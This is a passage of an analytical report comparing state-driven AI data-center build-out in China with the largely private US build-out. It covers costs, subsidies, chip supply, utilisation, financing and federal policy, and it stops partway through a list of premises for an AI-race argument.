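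Cheap electricity lowers the running costs of data centers in western China. A China Mobile manager says data centers pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. At full load, the difference saves a company about 4 million yuan (almost $600,000) a year per megawatt. The Huawei hardware for each megawatt costs about $13 million, so cheap power affects where companies build more than whether they build.

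Subsidies explain only part of the price difference, because the region also has a surplus of wind and solar power. One project sends this power to a computing cluster over a dedicated line instead of the public grid. Its first phase has a capacity of 360 MW and should deliver over 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. That averages only about 80 MW, so the data centers still need another source when there is little wind or sun.

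Local governments give small companies computing vouchers that cover part of the bill for renting computers, which also benefits data center owners if the companies rent more. The central government's promise to buy computing services has a similar effect. A builder with a guaranteed customer can borrow more easily, but public demand can also keep a poorly located data center in business.

The requirement to use domestic chips is the condition most likely to deter data center builders from taking public money. In 2025 the government required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. A company that accepts even a small grant could therefore lose the right to install Nvidia chips anywhere in the project. At American prices, Nvidia's hardware costs about 40% less per H100e than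 Huawei's, so a grant would have to cover about 40% of the cost of the Huawei hardware to close the gap. In practice builders give up less than this, because few companies in China can buy Nvidia's chips at American prices.

The ministry's September plan is looser, with a general instruction to do more to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips but no quota. City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* points out that this doesn't guarantee independence from foreign technology. The government has also been widening the choice of Chinese suppliers. In May 2026, nine types of domestic AI chip, from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Biren, passed an official security review, which makes them easier to sell to sensitive industries.

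### Which trillions are plans and which are spending

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported in *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. Its unnamed sources said that state carriers would run most of the sites and that at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. Government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money, with bank loans and private capital supplying the rest. The sources also said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

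*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) argues that the reported investment was not new. When three government bodies issued guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025, officials predicted about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. If this is the same sum, the headline figure was an 18-month-old forecast. But Trivium's argument relies on the totals matching and doesn't explain the new details about bonds, state carriers and domestic technology. Officials may have kept an old total while working out a new way to fund it.

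The NDRC gave a different figure seven weeks after Bloomberg's report. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang said computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. These include state-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, so the money need not be mainly private.

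The industry ministry's 3.8 trillion yuan is for information infrastructure, which also includes mobile networks, fibre and other communications equipment. The figure covers telecom carriers and larger internet companies.

| Sum in yuan | What it covers | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 trillion | Information infrastructure, 2021–25 | Carriers and larger internet companies | Spent |
| 2 trillion (January 2025) | Data infrastructure over five years | No breakdown | Official forecast |
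| 2 trillion (June 2026) | State-run data center network over five years | Mainly government bonds and state funds | Draft, from unnamed sources |
| At least 5 trillion (June 2026) | The same network plus power grid work | No breakdown | Draft, from unnamed sources |
| 4 trillion (July 2026) | Computing networks, 2026–30 | Mainly enterprises, state-owned and private | Official forecast |
| 3.8 trillion (September 2026) | Information infrastructure, 2026–30 | Carriers and larger internet companies | Ministry plan |

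Only the 3.7 trillion yuan is past spending. Adding the other sums would count some data centers two or three times, since a China Mobile site could fall under all of them. The NDRC's total for computing alone is larger than the ministry's total for all information infrastructure, so the two must cover different investors or different kinds of spending.

Totals for the Six Networks are also inconsistent. TelecomTV gives about 7 trillion yuan for all six, but the NDRC's July figures for computing and underground pipelines alone add up to 9 trillion.

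The ministry's total rises by less than 3% from one five-year period to the next, while its target for AI computing is about six times the 2025 level. Carriers probably expect to spend less on mobile networks, which they have largely built, and more on computing. They may also expect chips to get cheaper.

These sums would cover the 2030 target, which requires about 8.3 million H100e of new capacity. At about $27,000 per H100e for Huawei hardware and $12,500 for the building, that capacity would cost about 2.2 trillion yuan, not counting the replacement of old machines.

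The sums are small by American standards. Trivium expects the big American hyperscalers to invest $760 billion in 2026, more than the NDRC expects to be invested in all of China's computing networks over five years. Construction and labour cost less in China, but not by enough to make up for the roughly six-to-one gap in yearly spending.

### What the policy helps and what it wastes

RAND concluded in June 2025 that China's industrial policy would probably speed up its progress in AI. It expected subsidised computing and support for research, skilled workers and practical uses of AI to help most. In its view, state support made an already strong private industry more competitive. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

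The report's main example of waste was the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. Schaefer's account of the local building race suggests that this happens because state firms and government agencies often installed their own machines instead of renting from a cloud company, so many small data centers competed for the same scarce chips. A large cloud company can keep its chips busier by shifting them between customers.

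RAND also thought some obstacles would be hard to overcome even with massive state support, above all the export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Developers had to choose between using the best available chips to improve their models in the short term and moving to Chinese chips to be safer from future sanctions. At the time, they had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. Beijing was funding work on alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA software, but RAND judged Chinese software too immature to replace Western tools fully.

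More recent figures support RAND on the chip shortage. Buying all the AI chips that Chinese designers will make in 2026, about 1.1 million H100e, and installing them in new data centers would cost about $43 billion at the prices above. The draft network reported by Bloomberg would cost about $60 billion a year, so it could use the country's whole output and leave none for Alibaba or ByteDance. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, expects demand for Chinese AI servers to exceed supply during the current plan.

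More money for data centers would therefore mostly raise prices or shift chips between buyers until factories can make more. The government is also working to increase production. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that China wants to go from under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, to 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. The last figure looks very ambitious because the country can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

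### How much would exist without the state

Most of China's AI data centers would probably exist without the computing programmes, because Chinese companies have plenty of commercial reasons to build them. Daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the end of March 2026, over 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024. Alibaba alone has set aside 380 billion yuan for computing and AI infrastructure, Exame reports, nearly a fifth of the sum for the draft network reported by Bloomberg.

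The official targets also seem to follow the build-out more than drive it. China almost reached the 2025 goal a year early and is on course to pass the 2030 goal about two years early. The programmes may have contributed to that growth, but a target doesn't usually explain why companies build faster than it requires.

The investment figures give a rough upper limit on what the state programmes could add. If the government goes ahead with the 2 trillion yuan network, and if that money is part of the NDRC's 4 trillion, the state-run network would account for half of the investment expected by 2030. The programmes would add less than that, because China Mobile and China Telecom would have built some of the sites anyway for commercial reasons, and some of the chips they bought would otherwise have gone to private companies. A reasonable guess is that the programmes could add a quarter to a third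 of the investment, but nobody has published the project-level data needed to test this.

The state has had more influence on where companies build. Inner Mongolia had about 297 EFLOPS of AI computing in May 2026, roughly a seventh of the national total. Cheap power would have drawn some companies there anyway, but without the hub policy and the carriers' fibre links, more would probably have stayed near Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where electricity costs more.

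The NDRC is holding back some computing capacity for now to protect the market for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. It has not let buyers import and power up the roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong. If it had, the increase in China's official total in the first nine months of 2026 could have been about 60% larger.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on future American policy. If the United States kept selling H200s for years, Chinese developers would have lost a lot of computing capacity for little benefit. But Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China, and Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, so a domestic supply has become more valuable.

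The state's largest contribution to computing capacity is probably in chip factories. Domestic chips account for most of the capacity China has added in 2026, and the government has long supported their makers through its National Integrated Circuit Investment Fund and other programmes. Private companies could have built the data centers and paid for the electricity themselves, but without state support for chip-making they would have had far fewer legal chips to install.

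## Built capacity and used capacity in China

A Chinese data center can be complete, have power and appear in the official total while its chips do very little. It may have no customers, or its chips may be too old for current AI models. One way to estimate how much of a country's capacity does useful work is:

used capacity = installed capacity × share of chips suited to current AI work × utilisation

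Utilisation here means the share of the suitable chips' capacity used for paid or planned work over a period. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that a monitoring platform in Shenzhen covers 1.37 million petaflops (1,370 EFLOPS) of installed AI computing capacity, about 72% of the national total. That implies a total of about 1,900 EFLOPS, close to the official figure of 1,882 for March 2026. The two percentages in each row below are assumptions.

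| Case | Installed (EFLOPS) | Suitable chips | Utilisation | Used (EFLOPS) | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,900 | 50% | 30% | 285 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 1,900 | 70% | 50% | 665 | 0.7 |
| Strong | 1,900 | 85% | 75% | 1,211 | 1.2 |

The same chips do four times as much work in the strong case as in the weak one. American operators leave chips idle too, so only the difference in usage rates between the countries affects the comparison. If American companies used 70% of their capacity and Chinese companies 50%, an American lead of 7 to 1 in installed chips would become about 10 to 1 in chips in use.

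### Evidence of idle data centers

The lowest utilisation figures come from western China. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in the Australian think tank journal The Strategist, reports rates "as low as 20 to 30 percent" at some western sites, against a government goal of more than 60%. It doesn't date the rates or name the sites. These rates describe the worst cases, so they don't represent a national average. The article is also careless with some other numbers, such as when it equates 200 exaflops with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that reaches less than 2 exaflops on the standard 64-bit test.

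It is also unclear what the 20 to 30% figure measures. The government's limits on new construction depend on how much rack space operators have filled, which doesn't show how heavily the chips are used. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer cites a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28% for China and 60% for the United States, but this rate doesn't measure chip use either. She uses it to show how many Chinese state firms and agencies still run their own machines instead of using cloud services.

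Ulanqab seems much busier than the worst western sites. Xinmin Weekly's *“热”算力的“冷”朋友* (2026) puts the city's operating and planned capacity at 12.5 GW in mid-2026 and the room for growth at more than ten times what was running in 2025. This implies that no more than about 1.2 GW was running in 2025. The city's data centers drew an average of 0.9 GW in the first half of 2026. If they were using only 30% of their capacity, they would have needed 3 GW in operation, more than twice the 2025 level. Idle chips also draw some power, so electricity use can't give an exact utilization rate.

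Revenue is a poorer guide to how much capacity is used. CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026) reports that Ulanqab's computing industry earned 5.68 billion yuan ($849 million) from January to August, or about $106 million a month. The hypothetical 100 MW American site in the Carnegie study would earn nearly twice as much with a fraction of the power. But Alibaba runs its own services on its machines in Ulanqab, and operators such as VNET may earn rent for buildings and power rather than for computing.

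Counting unbuilt projects can also make waste look worse than it is. Most of Ulanqab's 12.5 GW is capacity that companies have planned but not finished, rather than idle machines. The Strategist reports that several expansions have stopped, which costs much less than completing them and finding no customers.

### Why builders got ahead of demand

Local officials had strong reasons to approve data centers and little reason to worry about who would use them, because construction raises a province's economic output immediately while losses appear years later. According to The Strategist, local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and help with housing. Shaanxi, which is not one of the national hubs, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks for data companies in the hope of becoming one. Schaefer adds that officials had digitalisation targets to meet.

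At a Party meeting before the Ulanqab visit, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He also criticised officials who invest hastily and have left their posts by the time the debts appear.

The early targets made the problem worse. A national plan for 2021 to 2023 called for the number of server racks to grow by 20% a year, a target a province could meet without any AI customers. Officials approved many of these sites before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A hall designed for ordinary servers can't easily take modern AI racks, which draw about ten times as much power.

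Many sites also ended up with small clusters of different chips. Software written for Nvidia's GPUs must be adapted before it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. When different chips share a training run, the faster ones often wait for the slower ones. The Strategist also mentions a shortage of skilled operators, which makes mixed clusters harder to keep running.

Distance from users only partly explains where companies process their data. The Strategist argues that eastern companies process theirs in the east because inference needs quick responses. Some games and machine controls do need them, but most chatbots don't. China Mobile's network in the central province of Hubei has a delay of only 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight national hubs, according to Wang and Wu.

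Moving large amounts of data is a more serious obstacle. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) of video takes about nine days to cross a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, says in an article translated by Ginger River that a traditional network loses half its efficiency when more than 0.5% of data packets are lost, and almost all of it above 1%. At half efficiency, the transfer would take more than two weeks. Many remote sites also lacked enough fibre, so their operators paid more for transmission, which offset part of their savings on electricity.

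Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu also subsidized computing with more generous vouchers than poorer western cities offered, so small AI companies had less reason to look for cheap capacity far away. Guizhou, one of the best-known western hubs, has not made a profit on its data center expansion despite large subsidies.

### Shortage at the same time

Some Chinese companies were short of computing power while machines elsewhere stood idle. A June 2025 RAND study reported complaints from ByteDance and Baidu that they didn't have enough computing power, and criticised the wasteful allocation of AI chips.

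Good chips were clearly scarce in 2026. DeepSeek reportedly got less than a tenth of the Huawei chips it wanted, and the price of a server with eight Nvidia H200s tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. An owner who kept such a server fully rented for three years would need to charge about 29 yuan ($4.30) per chip per hour to recover the purchase price. At the previous year's price, about 10 yuan would have been enough. This strongly pushes up rents for new machines, though owners who bought earlier can afford to charge less.

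Idle chips do little to relieve this shortage because they are often the wrong kind or in the wrong place. A developer that needs 10,000 closely connected chips for a training run can't easily replace them with twenty clusters of 500 in different provinces. Older chips may have too little memory for a large model, and a company whose software depends on CUDA may not want to spend months adapting it for other chips just to save on rent.

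A data center may be empty because of the chip shortage. A local government can build the hall and connect the power, then find that its operator can't buy suitable chips. Poor allocation makes the shortage worse, because Alibaba and ByteDance can't install chips that have gone to state agencies with little use for them.

Some of the contrast is also due to timing. Use of AI models in China has grown so fast since 2024 that sites with few customers then may be busy now.

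China's electricity discounts for data centers are doubtful evidence of weak demand. The discounts, which began in November 2025, are worth up to 50% and go to data centers with domestic chips. The Strategist treats them as a sign that data centers lacked customers, but they also offset the cost of the extra power that Chinese chips use. The government would have reason to offer them even if every data center were full.

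### Sending work to free machines

China's main remedy is the national integrated computing network, which is supposed to find free capacity and send work to it. A customer submits a job, and a scheduling platform chooses a site based on the job's urgency, the chips it needs and the customer's budget. The data and software then go to that site, and the results come back over the network.

Some computing jobs can run farther from their users than others. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compares remote surgery to an ambulance in an emergency lane, while training large models and rendering films can wait. Much inference can also run in distant data centers. At a hospital in Jingzhou, Hubei, an AI system gives a preliminary reading of a CT scan in under ten seconds, and an extra 10 milliseconds each way would add about 0.2% to that time.

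The government has paid more attention to these questions in 2026. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for orderly construction and better monitoring and scheduling, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). He also wanted domestic hardware and software to go from merely usable to highly effective. In July, Premier Li Qiang's cabinet said officials should balance building the Six Networks with using them and pay more attention to managing them, Xinhua (2026) reported.

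The network is further along in monitoring machines than in sharing them. The Shenzhen platform, at Pengcheng Laboratory, can show how much capacity different regions have, but it can't make Alibaba rent out a cluster reserved for the company's own models. A standards committee has issued nine technical documents to help different systems work together. These should make it easier to describe a job and find a site to run it, although developers will still have to adapt their programs to different chips.

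Better scheduling could still be valuable. In the middle case above, China has 1,330 EFLOPS of suitable capacity and uses half of it. Raising utilisation to 60% would add 133 EFLOPS of used capacity. Matching that gain with new chips, also used half the time, would take about 270,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what China's designers will make in 2026. The gain would be smaller if most of the idle time is on chips nobody wants.

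### Training across 2,000 kilometres

Liu proposes a more ambitious use of the network, with distant data centers sharing a single training run. In an article published on 16 October 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, he writes that Chinese tests with large AI models reached 98% of single-site efficiency across sites 2,000 km apart. Liu is chief scientist at a laboratory that develops such networks, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

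The 98% figure is hard to interpret without the size of the model, the number of chips and how often the sites exchanged results. In a common method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites then combine their corrections. The volume of data slows this exchange more than the signal delay does, since light takes only about 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 km of fibre. A full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, which takes 4 seconds to send at 400 gigabits a second.

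Suppose each training step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during the transfer.

| Illustrative set-up | Calculation | Transfer | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion numbers, exchange after every step | 20 s | 0.04 s | 99.8% |
| 100 billion numbers, exchange after every step | 20 s | 4 s | 83% |
| 100 billion numbers, exchange after every ten steps | 200 s | 4 s | 98% |
| 100 billion numbers, every step, ten times as many chips | 2 s | 4 s | 33% |

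A small model could therefore pass 98% easily. A large one could reach it by exchanging corrections less often, though this can make the finished model worse. Engineers can also send some corrections while the chips are still calculating. Reaching 98% is hardest with many chips, because they finish each step sooner and leave less time for the transfer. Training with many chips is also the most important case for competing with the largest American clusters.

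Even a reliable result with two sites wouldn't show that China could combine dozens of small ones, because each additional site adds links that can fail, and a site with slow chips can delay the rest. The method is most promising for a few large, modern data centers with similar chips, such as those in the national hubs, which had more than 80% of the country's AI capacity in March 2026.

### Xi's instructions at Ulanqab

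Accounts of Xi's visit on 16 October 2026 differ on whether he warned against building too many data centers. Xinhua's first report, as quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, contains no such warning. It says Xi called for careful planning, secure supplies, efficient operation of finished projects and completion of the rest on schedule, and asked officials to coordinate computing with electricity and water. The state television version in HK01's *習近平內蒙古烏蘭察布考察 促搞好綠色算力為新質生產力作貢獻* has the same instructions, also without a warning.

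The warning appeared the next day in a longer feature, Xinhua's *“有高远目标，更有耐心有定力”* (2026). Xi said he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then rushes out. He also criticised "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition, and development that ignores local conditions.

Xi was speaking about new quality productive forces and China's leading industries in general. The headline of *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, nevertheless presented his remarks as a rare warning about the computing industry. Ginger River also placed the warning next to his praise for computing in Inner Mongolia. Their reading has some basis, because in the same feature Xi named computing as a field in which China has caught up with or overtaken other countries, so it is one of the leading industries he had in mind.

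His concern wasn't new either. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI and asked provinces to build on their own strengths. Ulanqab has clear natural advantages for data centers, and Xi praised its rapid growth, so officials there could reasonably conclude that the warning was meant for provinces with fewer advantages.

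## The US government's part in a private build-out

In the United States, company boards and their investors make most of the decisions that China's ministries try to coordinate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four biggest spenders' October guidance on capital spending (buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment). The table shows this guidance alongside their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

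| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | about –$26 billion |

Published totals for 2026 range from about $670 billion to more than $800 billion, mainly because they have different dates and cover different companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave $670 billion in June, before the companies raised their planned spending. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) gives about $730 billion for the same four firms, then adds Oracle, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies. Adding only SpaceX's planned $88 billion would bring the total to between $808 billion and $828 billion, though some of SpaceX's investment goes to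 rockets and satellites.

Not all of the four companies' spending goes to AI either. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

### Borrowing and the autumn sell-off

The four companies could once pay for their data centers out of profits. Their combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $209 billion in autumn 2025 to $62 billion a year later, by Fitzgerald's count. Alphabet (2026) told investors in June that it would use debt and new shares as well as its own cash. In October Meta (2026) announced share offerings of about $35 billion and plans to sell another $60 billion gradually.

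AI companies have borrowed more than $500 billion in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. Hyperscalers raised $279 billion of that by issuing bonds, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. That equals almost 40% of the four companies' capital spending, although the bond figure also includes Oracle and some of the money may fund spending in later years.

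Investors became less willing to finance this in the autumn. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results, and the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt*. Lenders also charged more, but the increases varied widely. CNA reports the three-month change in the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark.

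| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud company | 5.57 |

The rise in the spread would add $1.5 million to the annual interest on $1 billion of new debt for one of the big four, and $56 million for CoreWeave. Lenders also look at who will rent the building. The spread rose by 0.61 points for a data center company with Amazon as its tenant and by 2.9 points for one with CoreWeave.

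CoreWeave now plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at these rates (about 17.5%) through 2027. It expects to pay 7 to 7.5% on a loan secured by its Nvidia chips. The sell-off has therefore made building much harder for some smaller companies but has done little to stop the largest. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) forecasts that fundraising will slow but not stop. The four companies all gave their guidance before the fall on 5 November, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether the sell-off slows them.

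### Federal money

The federal government pays for very little of the build-out. It spends some money, offers tax breaks, removes obstacles, and uses tariffs to pressure companies to make chips in the United States.

| Measure | How it works | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | Grants and tax credits for chip factories | Tax credit raised from 25% to 35% in 2025 |
| Intel stake | Grants exchanged for shares | $5.7 billion paid; up to $3.2 billion more for later work |
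| Government computing | Contracts and shared machines | Small next to private spending |
| AI Action Plan | Instructions and advice to agencies | Policy since July 2025, with no budget of its own |
| Permits and federal land | Faster reviews; sites to lease | Order in force since July 2025; four initial sites |
| Grid connection | New rules for large users | Proposals from six grid operators by December 2026 |
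| Tariffs and trade deals | Duties, with relief for firms that build US factories | 25% duty on some advanced chips since January 2026 |

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, about as much as the four companies spent every 17 days in the third quarter of 2026. The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion, depending on milestones such as finishing a factory. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* describes how the Trump administration changed the terms in August 2025. Intel received $5.7 billion at once, without having to meet the milestones, and issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department at roughly $21 each.

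Intel set aside another 159 million shares to release to the government as it earns up to $3.2 billion for making government chips. It released about 24 million of them in the nine months to late September 2026, which suggests payments of around $480 million. The 9.9% stake that Intel announced includes all the shares it set aside, so the government actually holds less.

Court papers from a shareholder lawsuit show that officials pressed Intel hard to accept the deal. Two weeks before Intel signed, President Trump had called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned that rejecting the offer could have consequences he couldn't predict.

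The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) describes the stake as free and argues that officials are poor at picking winners. The government did pay mostly with money it had already promised. But it gave up the milestones, its best means of making Intel finish particular factories. The case for the deal is that Intel badly needed cash, and taxpayers will share in the gains if the company recovers.

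The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control, because the Commerce Department must usually vote as Intel's board recommends. It has more informal influence, both at Intel and at other companies. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, the company said senior officials had helped convince its board that his return posed no risk to national security.

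The federal government helps data centers mainly through the tax system, by letting companies deduct the cost of equipment early instead of over its working life. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing this benefit would cost their hypothetical 100 MW site $61 million, or about 0.6% of its value. They advise governments not to subsidise such a profitable industry, partly because chips cost so much that only a very large subsidy would change where companies build.

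Government purchases are also small. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even at their full value, the contracts equal about 0.1% of the big companies' capital spending in 2026. The Energy Department has a larger project, Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At the B200's rated speed, it would provide about 230,000 H100e, or 1% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

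### Tariffs and chip plants

The Trump administration uses tariffs to push chip makers to build in the United States. Under a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. A company that builds a chip plant can import chips free of the special chip duties, up to a limit that depends on the size of the plant. This rewards TSMC for expanding in Arizona, although it started building there years before the deal.

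Tariffs can also hurt the data centers the government wants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues considered a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it. Their 100 MW site would lose $172 million in value, nearly three times what the tax benefit is worth and about as much as a three-month delay would cost. The January 2026 duty avoids most of this problem by exempting chips for American data centers.

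### Permits, land and the grid

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for faster permits, a stronger grid and more American chip factories, but set no target for computing capacity. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to speed up reviews of data centers that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand. The order can do little for a project on private land that needs only state and local permits.

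The order also opened federal land to data centers. The Energy Department chose four initial sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers would pay for construction. Some of these sites already have power lines and security from their work on nuclear research or weapons.

Grid connections matter to more projects. On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to write rules for connecting large electricity users. After reading hundreds of public comments, FERC decided that ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis's *FERC presses grid operators on data center large load interconnections* (2026). In June 2026 it instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules or change them. The aim was to handle requests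 for power within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*.

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that all six operators had responded with proposals by December. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, proposes to study a data center and its power plant together in one 12-month cycle. A data center could connect sooner if it agreed to cut its demand within five minutes of being told to. If it failed to do so once, PJM would suspend the arrangement for 120 days. After a second failure, PJM would end the arrangement.

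The operators also want large users to pay for more of the grid upgrades they need. SPP, whose grid covers much of the central United States, would share the cost of upgrades among its customers only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The two limits are equal for a 50 MW data center. A 1 GW campus would get at most $25 million, or $25,000 per megawatt, and would pay for the rest itself.

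FERC's decisions show how hard it is to speed up connections without a national rule. In October 2026, it turned down most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

PJM wants several of its new connection rules to start on 16 March 2027, almost 17 months after the Energy Department's direction. OpenAI took 13 months to open the first part of its site in Abilene, Texas. That site and xAI's Colossus data centers in Tennessee are two of the fastest American projects, but neither benefited from the new rules, because the main Texas grid and the grid that serves Colossus are outside the six regions.

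### How far this is state industrial mobilisation

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the worldwide build-out "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history". In the United States, companies are doing most of the mobilising. The US build-out counts as state industrial mobilisation, under the definition used for China, only where the government changes what those companies do.

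American policy on chip factories partly meets that definition. Grants, tax credits and tariffs have probably led TSMC and others to build more in the United States than they would have on cost alone. The Intel deal is a weaker example because the government put in money and took shares but dropped conditions that directed construction.

US policy on data centers mostly doesn't meet the definition of industrial mobilisation. The federal government has no counterpart to China Mobile, sets no capacity target and doesn't tell companies which regions to build in. Faster permits and grid connections let Amazon or Google carry out plans they already had. That could still add a lot of capacity, because delays are costly, but gives officials little say over what the companies build.

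Export controls are the main exception, since they direct chips away from Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chips are in short supply, so some that would have gone to China go to American data centers instead.

### Who loses if demand fails

American shareholders, lenders and outside investors would share the first losses if too few customers wanted the new capacity. Meta, for example, is putting up only 20% of the $41 billion for data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent once they are ready. Other investors are providing about $33 billion, although Meta's leases partly protect them.

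Households could lose money too, through their electricity bills. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that PJM was 6,831 MW short of the generating capacity it needed for 2028–29. PJM planned to buy new supply on contracts of up to 15 years and spread the cost, up to about $1.4 billion a year, across all customers in each zone. If the data centers closed early, other customers would still pay for the power plants. In September 2026, FERC suspended the plan for five months, largely over who should pay. The Energy Department argued that large users should.

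In China the state would bear more of the loss, because it owns the telecom carriers and many of the banks, and through any bonds it issues for data centers. Alibaba's and Tencent's shareholders would also lose money. State backing makes a sudden collapse in funding less likely, but it also lets poorly used sites stay open longer.

American companies get an earlier warning than Chinese officials when investors lose confidence. CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose within weeks, while Chinese officials were still dealing in 2026 with data centers approved before ChatGPT. But the biggest American companies have made commitments that limit how quickly they can change their plans. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital spending for the year. China's government can stop approving projects or redirect chips by order, as it did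 with the H200s in Hong Kong, but it may learn of weak demand later than American companies do.

### Dollars and computing power

The four companies' spending in 2026 is six times China's expected average yearly spending on computing networks. The gap in the computing power this money buys is even wider, because Huawei's hardware costs more for the same rated speed. The calculation below uses ChinaTalk's hardware and construction prices and assumes Nvidia chips in the United States and Huawei chips in China.

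| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per year | $730 billion | $118 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Cost per H100e, with building | $24,300 | $39,500 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Capacity the money could buy | 30 million H100e | 3 million H100e | 10 to 1 |
| New chips available in 2026 | 16.6 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e | 15 to 1 |

The third row overstates what either country will build, because the US figure includes warehouses and the Chinese figure includes network links. The last row assumes that 72% of Nvidia's output goes to American sites, and it leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips. For China, it counts only domestically produced chips.

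Chinese companies could therefore afford almost three times as much new capacity as domestic chip makers can supply. Imports would narrow that gap. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China would have about 1.7 million H100e of new chips, and the American lead in the last row would fall to about 10 to 1.

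## The argument that China's build-out requires a US lead

American officials and technology companies often cite China's data centers as a reason to build faster at home. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The Chinese state is mobilising to close the gap in compute capacity.
2. This will give China usable capacity close to the American level or above it.
3. A country with more capacity will develop better AI.
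4. Better AI will bring a lasting economic or military advantage.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the costs of racing to prevent one.

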